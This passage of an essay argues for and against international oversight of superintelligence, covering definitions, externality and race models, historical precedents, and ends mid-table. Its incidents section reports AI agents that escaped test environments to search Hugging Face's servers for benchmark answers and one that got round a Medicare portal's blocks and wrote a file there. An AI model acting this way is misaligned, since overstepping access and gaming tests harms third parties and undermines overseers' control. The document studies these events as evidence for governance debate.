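# Why a programme to build superintelligence would need international oversight

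## What the argument claims and where it comes from

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in essentially every field of thought. Nobody has built it, though several of the largest technology companies say they are trying. Supporters of international oversight argue that, because success or failure would affect people in every country, several states should jointly have the authority to inspect a superintelligence programme, set conditions on it and, if necessary, halt it.

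### The terms, and how far the builders say they have got

Most accounts place artificial general intelligence (AGI) one step before superintelligence. AGI is AI that can do essentially all economically useful mental work at least as well as people, though writers set different thresholds. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, require an AGI to perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, also requires the system to be cheaper than people at every level of expertise.

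Superintelligence has no agreed measure. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, has defined it as "AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way", but Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*, which quotes him, adds that it has no generally accepted technical threshold. In 2026 the US government has also used "super intelligence" as a loose name for AI in general. Without an agreed measure, it is harder for a supervisor to know which programmes fall under the rules. The rules could instead use something countable, such as training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model.

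An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems improving AI. A system that is good at AI research helps produce a successor that is better at it, which then helps produce a still better one, and the same loop can run through the design and manufacture of chips. Rendall and colleagues think that the large part AI coding agents already play in AI engineering is arguably an early stage of this process. They also report sceptics' objection that even brilliant ideas have to pass through procurement, production and adoption before they change an economy, and they cite the philosopher David Thorstad, who has written what may be one of the strongest cases against the whole hypothesis. The speed of the transition matters for oversight because states can watch and adapt if superintelligence comes slowly, but will have no time to set up a new authority if it follows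 AGI within months.

According to News' *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026), Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are spending heavily on more capable systems. Meta calls its laboratory Meta Superintelligence Labs. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, describes his company as "a superintelligence research company". An essay in Persuasion cites this description alongside his warnings about the danger. On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving".

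Wang was reacting to a mathematician at Anthropic who said he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, with help from the company's model Claude. Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, reported that mathematicians were still scrutinising the proof. Outlook India lists the hypothesis as unsolved and credits an unreleased version of Claude with a smaller result, which raised a related mathematical bound from 41.6% to 67.2%. The same article notes that no AI system has yet developed its own successor without people. Forecasts by outsiders are less bold than Wang's but are getting closer to his. The 2,778 experts in a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues gave even odds that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and many forecasters now expect AGI within a decade.

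### Supervision, joint building and prohibition

People discussing international control often conflate three arrangements. Under international supervision, companies or states run their own programmes, and an authority that several states hold together can inspect them, set conditions and stop them. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed such an authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. A joint project is a single programme that several governments sponsor and oversee, as in Forethought's plan for a US-led consortium modelled on the satellite organisation Intelsat. A prohibition is an agreement that nobody builds superintelligence until stated conditions hold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher,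 Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement that would halt dangerous advances in capability and leave today's safe applications in use.

These approaches overlap in practice. A prohibition needs inspectors as much as a licensing system does. Members of Forethought's consortium would have to ban frontier training (the training of the most capable models) outside the consortium, so the joint project would include a partial ban. A supervisor that is allowed to withhold permission for as long as it sees fit could end up enforcing a prohibition without anyone amending the treaty.

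The distinction still matters because an objection to one arrangement often does not apply to the others. The expectation that an international consortium would be slow and bureaucratic is not in itself a reason to oppose inspectors. People who think superintelligence should never exist can also want inspectors for as long as companies keep trying to build it.

### The premises

Supporters seldom set the argument out in steps, but it comes to four premises and a conclusion:

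1. The risks of building superintelligence fall on people in every country, most of whom have no part in the decision.
2. Developers who compete with one another take more risk than each would take alone.
3. Whoever controls the result gains power over everyone else.
4. The world cannot rely on any company or any single state to correct this.

Therefore supervision must be international, and strong enough to stop the work.

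As stated, the premises are mostly claims of fact, and evidence could overturn any of them. The "must" in the conclusion also depends on moral views. Premise 1 relies on the view that nobody may impose a grave risk on others without being accountable to them, and premise 3 on the view that nobody should hold unchecked power over everyone else. The premise about competition is entirely empirical. Premise 4 is a forecast about behaviour that also involves a judgement, since how reliable a company or a state has to be depends on how bad a failure would be.

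Writers disagree about what a developer owes to the people at risk. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) derive a list of considerations for long-term policy from the distinctive features of superintelligence. According to the summary in *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, one is that anyone who forces a risk on others should in fairness give them a share of the reward, and that an existential risk (one that threatens humanity's survival or its whole future) involves everyone. A developer could meet that obligation by paying people, without any inspection of its work.

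Others ask for consent. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) cites prominent researchers who regard building superintelligence without humanity's explicit consent as an impermissible imposition. It also reports that more than 133,000 people have signed a statement by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, calling for international action to prevent uncontrolled development. International supervision could not deliver explicit consent, because approval by a board of government delegates falls far short of agreement by humanity. It would offer more than compensation but less than a referendum, because the people at risk would have a say only through their states, provided those states had a seat.

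One anonymous respondent in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that polled 272 experts, argued that developers keep the profits while society bears the harms, so they all race to be first and spend too little on safety. This is a single comment, and it is only as strong as its reasoning.

The claim about power has critics too. Rendall and colleagues cite several writers who think superintelligence could give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect a rival's nuclear deterrent even against a superintelligence. Unlike the claim about risk, the claim about power still applies if the developers keep perfect control of the system, because everyone else still has to ask whose orders it follows. If people lose control,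 nobody holds the power the system confers, and the case for oversight rests entirely on the harm to outsiders.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) supports premise 4 by arguing that companies, universities, states and open-source communities all take part in AI development, that their number is growing, and that none of them can coordinate the rest. It concludes that coordination is harder here than it was for nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. If that is right, supervision is hard to establish for the same reason that it is necessary.

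Companies sometimes slow down on their own, without a supervisor. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", and that they increasingly make such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories keep to comparable standards. These examples don't show whether a company would hold back for years while its rivals carried on, and premise 4 depends on that.

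The second half of the conclusion, the power to stop the work, rests on an assumption missing from the four premises, that nobody could repair the worst failures afterwards. If courts could remedy those failures by awarding damages, then fines and reporting duties might be enough. OpenAI's 2023 statement supplies the assumption by arguing that the possibility of existential risk rules out a merely reactive approach.

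The argument assumes that superintelligence is a real prospect. Critics writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2023), a US foreign-policy think tank, called claims that it was imminent speculative and technically disputed, and asked leaders to consider this before taking a step as dramatic as creating a new international agency. Three years of progress have weakened this objection but not removed it, because superintelligence is still hypothetical. Fearon raises a similar doubt, and Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. The case for oversight only requires that superintelligence be likely enough to justify preparing for it, which is a much lower probability than Wang claims.

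### From Good to OpenAI

The fear that machines might take control is older than the name "artificial intelligence". In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, Muehlhauser (2012) notes that Alan Turing expressed this fear in 1951. He also finds the idea of an intelligence explosion in a 1959 work by I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the Second World War.

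Good gave the idea its standard form in 1965, in "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

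The film-maker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that people who quote the passage usually drop that condition. They also drop the paper's opening sentence, in which Good wrote that human survival depended on building the machine early. In 1965 Good was arguing for haste, and he left the problem of control to the machine. By 1998 he had changed his mind. In a biographical note for an award from the IEEE Computer Society, written in the third person, he suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. He applied the premise about competition to states and called people lemmings, but he offered no remedy. Nobody read the note aloud at the ceremony, and Barrat learned of it from Good's former assistant after Good's death.

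The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed collaboration as a remedy in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 28*, a reading group's summary of the section on collaboration, he feared a race in which every team sacrifices safety for a better chance of winning. Collaboration would slow progress enough for considered responses, spread ideas about safety, reduce the damage from conflict and share the gains more evenly. He thought sharing might be a smaller sacrifice than it seems, because people who already have a great deal usually gain little from more. He also saw a reason to begin early, before anyone knows who will be ahead and would therefore lose most from fair terms. But few people think the matter important at that stage.

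Bostrom proposed the common good principle for that early stage, under which people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals". The principle specifies who should benefit but creates no body to check whether a developer complies, and a company could adopt it as a mission statement without giving anything up. Bostrom's more concrete suggestion, an international project almost completely isolated from the world, is a form of joint building.

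Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher whose comments the reading group printed, doubted that such secrecy would make sense if building AI turned out to be a long, incremental process. A software developer in the same discussion expected an international team to write bad software, and suggested a single core team with outside teams monitoring its work and looking for flaws. This suggestion is closer to supervision than anything in the summary of Bostrom's section.

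Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then three of OpenAI's leaders, published the institutional version of the argument in a statement on 22 May 2023. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They asked the leading developers to coordinate, either through a project that major governments would set up and existing efforts would join, or by agreeing on an annual limit to the growth of capability. They also expected that the world would eventually need an international authority over every effort above a threshold of capability or computing resources. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, limit how widely systems were deployed, and set security requirements for them. Companies could adopt parts of this voluntarily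 at first, and individual countries could follow. Companies and open-source projects below the threshold would not need licences or audits, and each country would decide questions such as what an AI may say.

The authors also explained why they did not propose to stop. They argued that the benefits were too large, the cost of building was falling every year and the number of builders was rising. Stopping would therefore take "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might fail. This is hard to reconcile with their hope that an authority could work by tracking compute and energy use. Builders who could evade a ban could presumably evade inspection too, unless permission to proceed gave most of them a reason to come forward.

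In their post of November 2026, Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" if it meant people lost their say over what comes next. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which could loosen as safety methods improve, and suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Altman had asked the UN Security Council in September for shared international standards, but the post includes nothing like the inspectorate of 2023. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should sit, who would check that laboratories followed the rules, or what would happen to those that broke them.

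## Risk imposed on people who have no say

A risk externality is the part of a risk that falls on people other than those who decide to take it. The first premise of the case for oversight is that building superintelligence creates a very large one. The people deciding are in danger too, so the externality does not necessarily lead them to a bad decision. It can do so when their share of the benefit would be much larger than their share of the harm.

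### When one country's sums differ from the world's

Suppose a single country is deciding whether to build. If the project succeeds, the world gains a benefit B, and the country keeps a share a of it. If the project fails, which happens with probability p, the world suffers a loss L, and the country bears a share b. The country's expected gain is (1 − p)aB − pbL, so building pays for it as long as

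p < aB / (aB + bL).

For the world as a whole both shares equal 1, and building pays only when

p < B / (B + L).

The two limits can be far apart. In an invented example, the benefit is 1 and the loss is 9. The country has 5% of the world's people and bears 5% of the loss, but it keeps half of the benefit. It gains on average by building at any risk below 0.5/(0.5 + 0.45), or about 53%, while the world as a whole gains only below 10%. At a risk of 30%, the country's expected gain is about 0.2, and everyone else's combined expected loss is about 2.2.

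The limit depends on the ratio of the two shares, not their size. A company that receives only a hundredth of the benefit but bears a ten-thousandth of the loss has a higher limit than the country.

| Who decides (all numbers invented) | Share of benefit | Share of loss | Building pays below a risk of |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world as a whole | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| The country in the example | 0.5 | 0.05 | 53% |
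| The same country, if it shares the gains by population | 0.05 | 0.05 | 10% |
| A company largely shielded from the harm | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 92% |
| The same country, if it pays for all the harm and keeps half the gain | 0.5 | 1 | 5% |

When a equals b, the gap disappears and a selfish country makes the same choice as the world would. The argument therefore depends on benefits being shared less widely than harms. We can be fairly confident that the worst harms would be shared widely, since human extinction would spare no country. We can only guess how widely the benefits would be shared, because that depends on what the owner of a superintelligence would do with it. For example, a and b would be closer together if the owner sold a cure for cancer cheaply everywhere than if it kept the cure for its own citizens.

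Sharing the gains is thus a partial substitute for supervision. Bostrom and colleagues propose a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider compensating people in advance for the risk of harm when compensation afterwards would be impossible because the victims would be dead or the culprit bankrupt. They also warn that a builder that has to pay for all the harm it causes but gets credit for only part of the good may turn down projects that would benefit the world, as the table's last row illustrates.

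Even equal shares leave out people not yet born. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk. Someone who counts only their own life ignores the generations that extinction would prevent. An international board would not necessarily correct this, because its members would represent people alive now.

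The model also treats p as a known number that everyone agrees on. Nobody knows p for superintelligence, and a builder that believes the risk is 2% will go ahead whatever the shares are. A supervisor would then be useful mainly for giving a second opinion on the risk, because it has less to gain from going ahead.

### Safety as a global public good

The same shares determine how much a builder will spend on making its system safe. In the example, cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth 0.1 to the world but only 0.0095 to the country. If the cut costs 0.05, the country would lose by paying for it, even though the world as a whole would gain.

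Economists call something a public good if nobody can keep others from enjoying it and one person's enjoyment leaves no less for others. A stable climate is a common global example. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues argue that markets may supply too little AI safety because a company pays the whole cost of its precautions but captures only part of their value. States can also free-ride on one another's spending. But the paper allows that a state with enough money and enough at stake may supply a public good for its own benefit, whatever others do, a case economists call a privileged group. The United States might fund a great deal of safety research for this reason.

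The world needs restraint between countries as well as safety research. In *Friendly AI as a global public good*, Wulfsohn (2016) uses the economist Scott Barrett's classification of global public goods by what their supply depends on. Asteroid defence depends on the single best effort, so one capable country can provide it for everyone. Disease eradication depends on the weakest effort, and non-proliferation depends on mutual restraint. Wulfsohn puts the technical problem of making superintelligence safe in the same class as asteroid defence, and expects that governments would make a substantial attempt to solve it if they were not racing. He thinks it would be much harder to get countries to refrain from seizing the benefits for themselves, which he classes as mutual restraint.

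His analysis assumes that governments lead the development, which they do not at present. It also covers finding a safety method but not getting developers to use it. A method protects the world only if every developer near the frontier applies it, so the use of safety methods looks more like disease eradication, where Barrett thinks countries have to cooperate to set universal minimum standards. This supports having common rules and some way of checking compliance, but it does not by itself show that the checker needs the power to stop a programme.

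### Consent

Even if the expected benefits of building superintelligence outweigh the risks, people exposed to those risks without their consent could still have a moral complaint. At a 5% risk, the world in the example gains on average, but the country that builds superintelligence risks the lives of several billion people who never agreed to it. Similarly, most people think a surgeon needs a patient's permission even for an operation the patient would be wise to accept.

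Requiring literal consent from everyone would give each person on Earth a veto, even over medicines that would save others. A workable consent requirement has to settle for a fair procedure in which the people at risk are represented. But those people would want different things. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch, while people who are young and comfortable are better able to wait for a safer one. No level of risk suits them all, and no engineer can calculate the right one from the design of the machine. Choosing it is a political decision, and a laboratory that chooses alone makes that decision for everybody.

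A delegate from a dictatorship might not represent its citizens, but international oversight would still put the question of whether to take the risk to people the builder had not chosen.

### What the law requires before harm occurs

International law has a version of the same complaint, which began with a dispute over air pollution. In the 1920s and 1930s, sulphur dioxide from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, drifted down the Columbia valley and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. Canada and the United States took the dispute to arbitration. The tribunal ruled in 1941 that no state has the right to use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if the evidence of injury is clear and convincing.

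The tribunal also set rules for running the smelter, which required instruments to record the conditions and limited how much sulphur dioxide it could release. A privately owned plant therefore operated under terms that an international body had written. The precedent is encouraging for supporters of oversight, but the tribunal acted after the damage had happened, and it had authority only because both governments had agreed to it by treaty.

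The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, turned to harm that has not yet happened in its 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities. The articles cover lawful activities that carry a risk of significant physical harm in other countries. They define such a risk to include a low probability of disastrous harm, which is how many researchers would describe superintelligence. Under the articles, a state:

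- takes all appropriate measures to prevent the harm or minimise the risk;
- requires the operator to get authorisation, based on an assessment of possible cross-border harm;
- notifies the states likely to be affected, and in principle waits up to six months for their response before deciding whether to authorise the activity;
- consults them, if they ask, about preventive measures;
- tells them of an emergency without delay, by the fastest means it has.

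These are duties of diligence, so a state that took proper care has not broken them just because an accident happened. They also don't require the affected states to consent. If consultations fail, the state where the activity takes place must take the others' interests into account but may go ahead. The Commission explains in its commentary that any other rule would give the affected states a veto. A government may also withhold information vital to its national security or to protecting industrial secrets, and these exceptions could cover most of what an inspector of a frontier AI laboratory would want to see.

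States have never made the articles a treaty, but parts of them reflect law that already binds every state. In 2010 the International Court of Justice, ruling on a pulp mill on the river between Argentina and Uruguay, held that general international law can require an environmental impact assessment where an industrial project risks significant harm across a border. No one has established how far this duty applies to software. A machine that killed people abroad would cause physical harm, but copying files from a foreign server might not. Even read broadly, existing law would require a government to license a superintelligence programme, assess its risks and warn the rest of the world, but not to admit other countries to the programme or stop if they objected.

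### Two extreme risks and their reviewers

Small groups have judged risks to the whole planet before. In the summer of 1942, physicists met at Berkeley under Robert Oppenheimer to work out how an atomic bomb might function. Edward Teller suggested that the heat of the explosion might start a fusion reaction in the air's nitrogen and burn off the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, also in the group, checked the assumptions and found this extremely unlikely. Oppenheimer reported the concern to Arthur Compton, who ran that part of the project.

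Teller wrote up the question with Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin in a secret Los Alamos report dated August 1946, a year after the first test. They found that the burning air would lose energy through radiation faster than fusion could supply it, so the reaction would die out. They also thought further work was highly desirable because the argument was complex and experimental data were lacking.

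Everyone who reviewed the risk that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere worked for the Manhattan Project. Secrecy and the war made outside review impractical, and the reviewers were among the best physicists alive. But nobody outside the project could ask what level of risk they would accept. The novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Arthur Compton in 1959, reported that he would have stopped the work if the chance had been above about three in a million. Hans Bethe rejected that story and maintained that physics ruled out ignition entirely. If Buck's account is right, one administrator set the acceptable risk of ending the world, and the public did not learn the figure until 14 years after the first test.

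The physicists were right about the atmosphere, but American weapon designers later underestimated the power of a fusion bomb. They expected the Castle Bravo test in 1954 to yield roughly 6 megatons, and it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute little. Fallout reached inhabited atolls in the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

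Scientists handled the possible dangers of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, much more openly. Critics feared that its collisions might create black holes or a form of matter that would convert the Earth into more of the same matter. CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, published one safety study in 2003 and another in 2008, before the first beams circulated that September. Five physicists, four of them CERN staff, wrote the second study. A committee of outside scientists who advise CERN's governing council then reviewed that study and endorsed its conclusions.

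The central argument for the collider's safety was that cosmic rays have struck the Earth and the stars at higher energies for billions of years without destroying them. Critics replied that a black hole made by a cosmic ray would fly straight through the Earth, whereas one made by the collider might move slowly enough to stay. Physicists answered that white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even the fast ones, and have survived. Anyone with the training could check this reasoning without trusting CERN. But people who remained unconvinced had nowhere to take their case, and courts in the United States and Europe turned them away without settling the physics.

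*Probing the Improbable* (Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, 2010) uses the collider to argue that when an expert argument gives a tiny probability of disaster, the chance that the argument is flawed can matter more than the figure. Suppose an argument puts the risk at one in a billion but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the risk is one in ten thousand if the argument is flawed. The overall risk is then about one in ten million, a hundred times the stated figure. Independent reviewers make an undetected flaw less likely.

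Developers of superintelligence are less able to estimate the risk than either group of physicists was. They have no accepted theory from which to calculate it and no natural equivalent to observe. CERN thought outside review worthwhile for a danger that its staff considered negligible, so AI companies seem to have little reason to go without it for a danger that several of their leaders call serious.

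### AI agents in other people's systems

Until 2026, the harm AI development might do to outsiders was mostly hypothetical. That year, several developers admitted that AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, had entered systems without permission.

The best-known victim is Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing models, including an unreleased one without its usual safety filters, on a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym. The models escaped the closed test environment and searched Hugging Face's servers for the answers. The attack involved tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI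 said its own models were responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that the intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, and that Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models.

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August showed that, weeks before its models attacked Hugging Face, the company had missed signs that they were breaking out of their test environments (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Two independent research firms, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis the same day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI requested this analysis and limited it to the events of 7 to 13 July. The missed signs came before that period, so they fell outside the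 review. An authority with its own right of inspection would not have had to accept that limit.

Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York, so that attack was mainly an accident in which one American company harmed another. The Australian case crossed a border. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one government institute and turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The portal blocked some of its requests, but the agent found a way round the block. It read public and non-public files and wrote a small test file to the server.

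Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages that the government released in November to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of past test and training runs. On 10 September it emailed an address where the public reports security flaws, and almost 36 hours passed before anyone at the agency began to deal with the message. The Prime Minister's office heard on 19 September. Australia went 83 days without notice. OpenAI may not have known about the breach for about the first 54 of those days, but it knew for the last 29. During those last weeks Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, and did not mention the breach, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026).

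The damage was slight. The agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no sign that it had opened patient records. Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The government had feared that the agent had misused three other public websites, but Marles said its contact with them was normal. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) described the breach as possibly the first known hack of a government website by an AI agent.

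Other developers had similar accidents. Mynavi News reports that Google admitted on 18 September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems without permission during safety tests in May. It also reports that Meta disclosed an intrusion by its Muse Spark 1.1 model. Anthropic had announced in July that its Claude models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

These incidents are good evidence for part of the externality argument. A test in one country put people in another at risk, without anyone needing to intend harm. Those people had no part in the decision and learned about it when the developer chose to tell them. The Australian government's own monitoring did not catch the breach, so the government might never have found out without OpenAI's email. It also has little obvious recourse. The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала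 агентом OpenAI* reports that a taskforce is examining whether OpenAI broke Australian law, but that government sources thought this unlikely.

The incidents are much weaker evidence about superintelligence. The agents were trying to answer the questions they had been given. A Hugging Face employee who helped to write the company's account told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". People closed the holes and repaired the damage, whereas the case for a power to stop development rests on failures that nobody could repair. The incidents also can't be used to work out what p is. A duty to report quickly, better test environments and ordinary computer-crime law might deal with accidents of this size without any international authority. But one company took two months to notice what its agent had done on a foreign government's server, which gives outsiders a reason to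 doubt that it would notice something worse in time.

### Delay also has victims

Outsiders also stand to gain from superintelligence, and they lose something every day they go without it. About 170,000 people die each day. Bostrom makes this case forcefully, although his 2014 book did much to spread the fear of superintelligence. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. He rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette because a player could stay safe by declining to play.

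His simplest calculation assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. A superintelligence that defeated ageing might keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it kills everyone with probability x, life expectancy still rises if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any x below 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would fall to 33%.

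Bostrom then considers waiting while safety improves. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, his basic formula gives an optimal delay of about eight months when the risk starts at 20%, and about nine years when it starts at 50%. Beyond that point, more people would die while waiting than the extra safety would save. In his fuller models, the best plan is often to move quickly until the system exists and then pause for months or a few years, because researchers learn most about safety when they can study the system itself.

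This is a serious objection to any supervisor whose instinct is always to say no. It is a weaker objection to the externality argument, because the calculation treats everyone alive as one patient. If the cures reached only one outsider in a hundred, an outsider's average life expectancy after a successful launch would be about 54 years, and the highest risk worth taking for outsiders would be about 25%. The owners could still rationally accept a 97% risk. Bostrom says unequal gains between countries fall outside the paper's scope, but the disagreement between a and b is about exactly those gains.

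In a footnote to the paper, Bostrom allows the probability of doom to be read as the expected fraction of humanity that dies. His calculation then gives the same result for a 97% chance that everyone dies as for a plan that certainly kills 97% of people and gives the rest 1,400 years of life. Few people would consider these choices equivalent, or think the survivors' long lives gave them the right to choose the second, but an average of everyone's life expectancy doesn't account for consent.

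In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom also considers only people who exist now, and leaves the interests of future generations for later work. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in a reply called *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly in favour of rushing and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom, however, warns in his introduction to the online version that anyone trying to settle the best date would have to consider other important factors, and he states in the paper that its analysis does not on its own support any particular policy.

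Bostrom's practical advice allows for some supervision. Someone must be able to call a pause at the last stage, and he thinks competition may leave no single developer with enough of a lead to do it. He mentions a limited agreement in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle. But he worries that an international body with broad discretion over timing could delay the launch indefinitely, as each new group of officials finds its own reasons to wait. A supervisor that took the harm from delay seriously would need a deadline or a stated safety standard, so that a refusal could not continue indefinitely by default.

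### Other technologies impose risks too

Risk without consent is not enough by itself to justify international control, because governments would then have to control nearly everything. Aircraft fly over villagers who were never asked for their consent, coal power stations shorten the lives of people across borders, and drivers endanger pedestrians every day.

In the model, most everyday risks differ from this one in how evenly they are shared and how much harm they do. Drivers are also pedestrians, and people who live under flight paths take holidays by air, so over a lifetime each person's share of the benefit roughly matches their share of the harm. The harms are also small enough for insurers and courts to deal with, and frequent enough for engineers to learn from. Extinction would leave no one to compensate and no chance to learn from the mistake. This reply depends on the claim that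 superintelligence could cause harm on that scale, and someone who expects it to resemble an ordinary industrial technology has no reason to accept the reply.

Greenhouse gases are a harder example for supporters of oversight. The harm is global and the largest emitters are not the countries that will suffer most, yet no authority can order a state to stop emitting. Bostrom and colleagues accept that people often overlook risk externalities outside AI, and would apply their principle of compensation more widely. Their position is consistent, but the climate example suggests that states can recognise an unfair risk for decades without giving anyone the power to end it.

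When the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing to its neighbours, and workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout two days later. Within five months, states had agreed on a convention that obliges them to report such accidents promptly, but each kept the right to decide whether to run a reactor.

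## How competition lowers safety

The second premise of the case for oversight is that competition makes each developer take more risk than it would take alone. A developer with no rivals could still endanger the whole world, but it could spend as long as it liked on safety. When several developers are competing to build superintelligence, one that spends an extra month on precautions might be overtaken by a rival.

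### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the premise into a small mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, under four rules:

1. Each team has a fixed capability c, which measures how good it is at building AI.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
3. A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.
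4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference.

In one model of an AI race, a team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI first, and everyone gets 0 if the winner causes a disaster. If another team builds a working AI first, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 0, a team does not mind who wins, and at 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. Such extreme enmity may be realistic. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that recalls the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". In it, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (before Wang joined Meta) feared that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival.

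The simplest case has two teams, each of which knows how capable both are. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. To win, the follower must choose a safety level below s − Δ, so overtaking gives it a payoff of just under s − Δ. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the follower. Overtaking pays when

s − Δ > s(1 − e), that is, when s > Δ/e.

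The leader cuts its safety to Δ/e, its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, because the follower could overtake it if it were more careful. If its lead is at least as large as the enmity, it can stay at full safety. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the cuts could happen gradually, with each team reducing its precautions because the other has done so, until they reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its own choice.

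With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity is 0.5 instead, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. In the second case, both teams would prefer the leader to win at full safety, because the leader's payoff would rise from 0.4 to 1 and the follower's from 0.2 to 0.5. But if the leader chose full safety on its own, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.8 and raise its payoff above 0.5.

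In this model, a leader takes more care when its lead is longer or when losing would matter less to its rival. That result is more useful than the percentages, which are not forecasts. Nobody can measure a laboratory's skill and precautions on the same scale and subtract one from the other, and real developers make many decisions over several years, not one.

### More teams and more information

To compare races of different sizes, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. When μ is close to 0, skill hardly matters and the teams take no precautions at all. With μ set to 1, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

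| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
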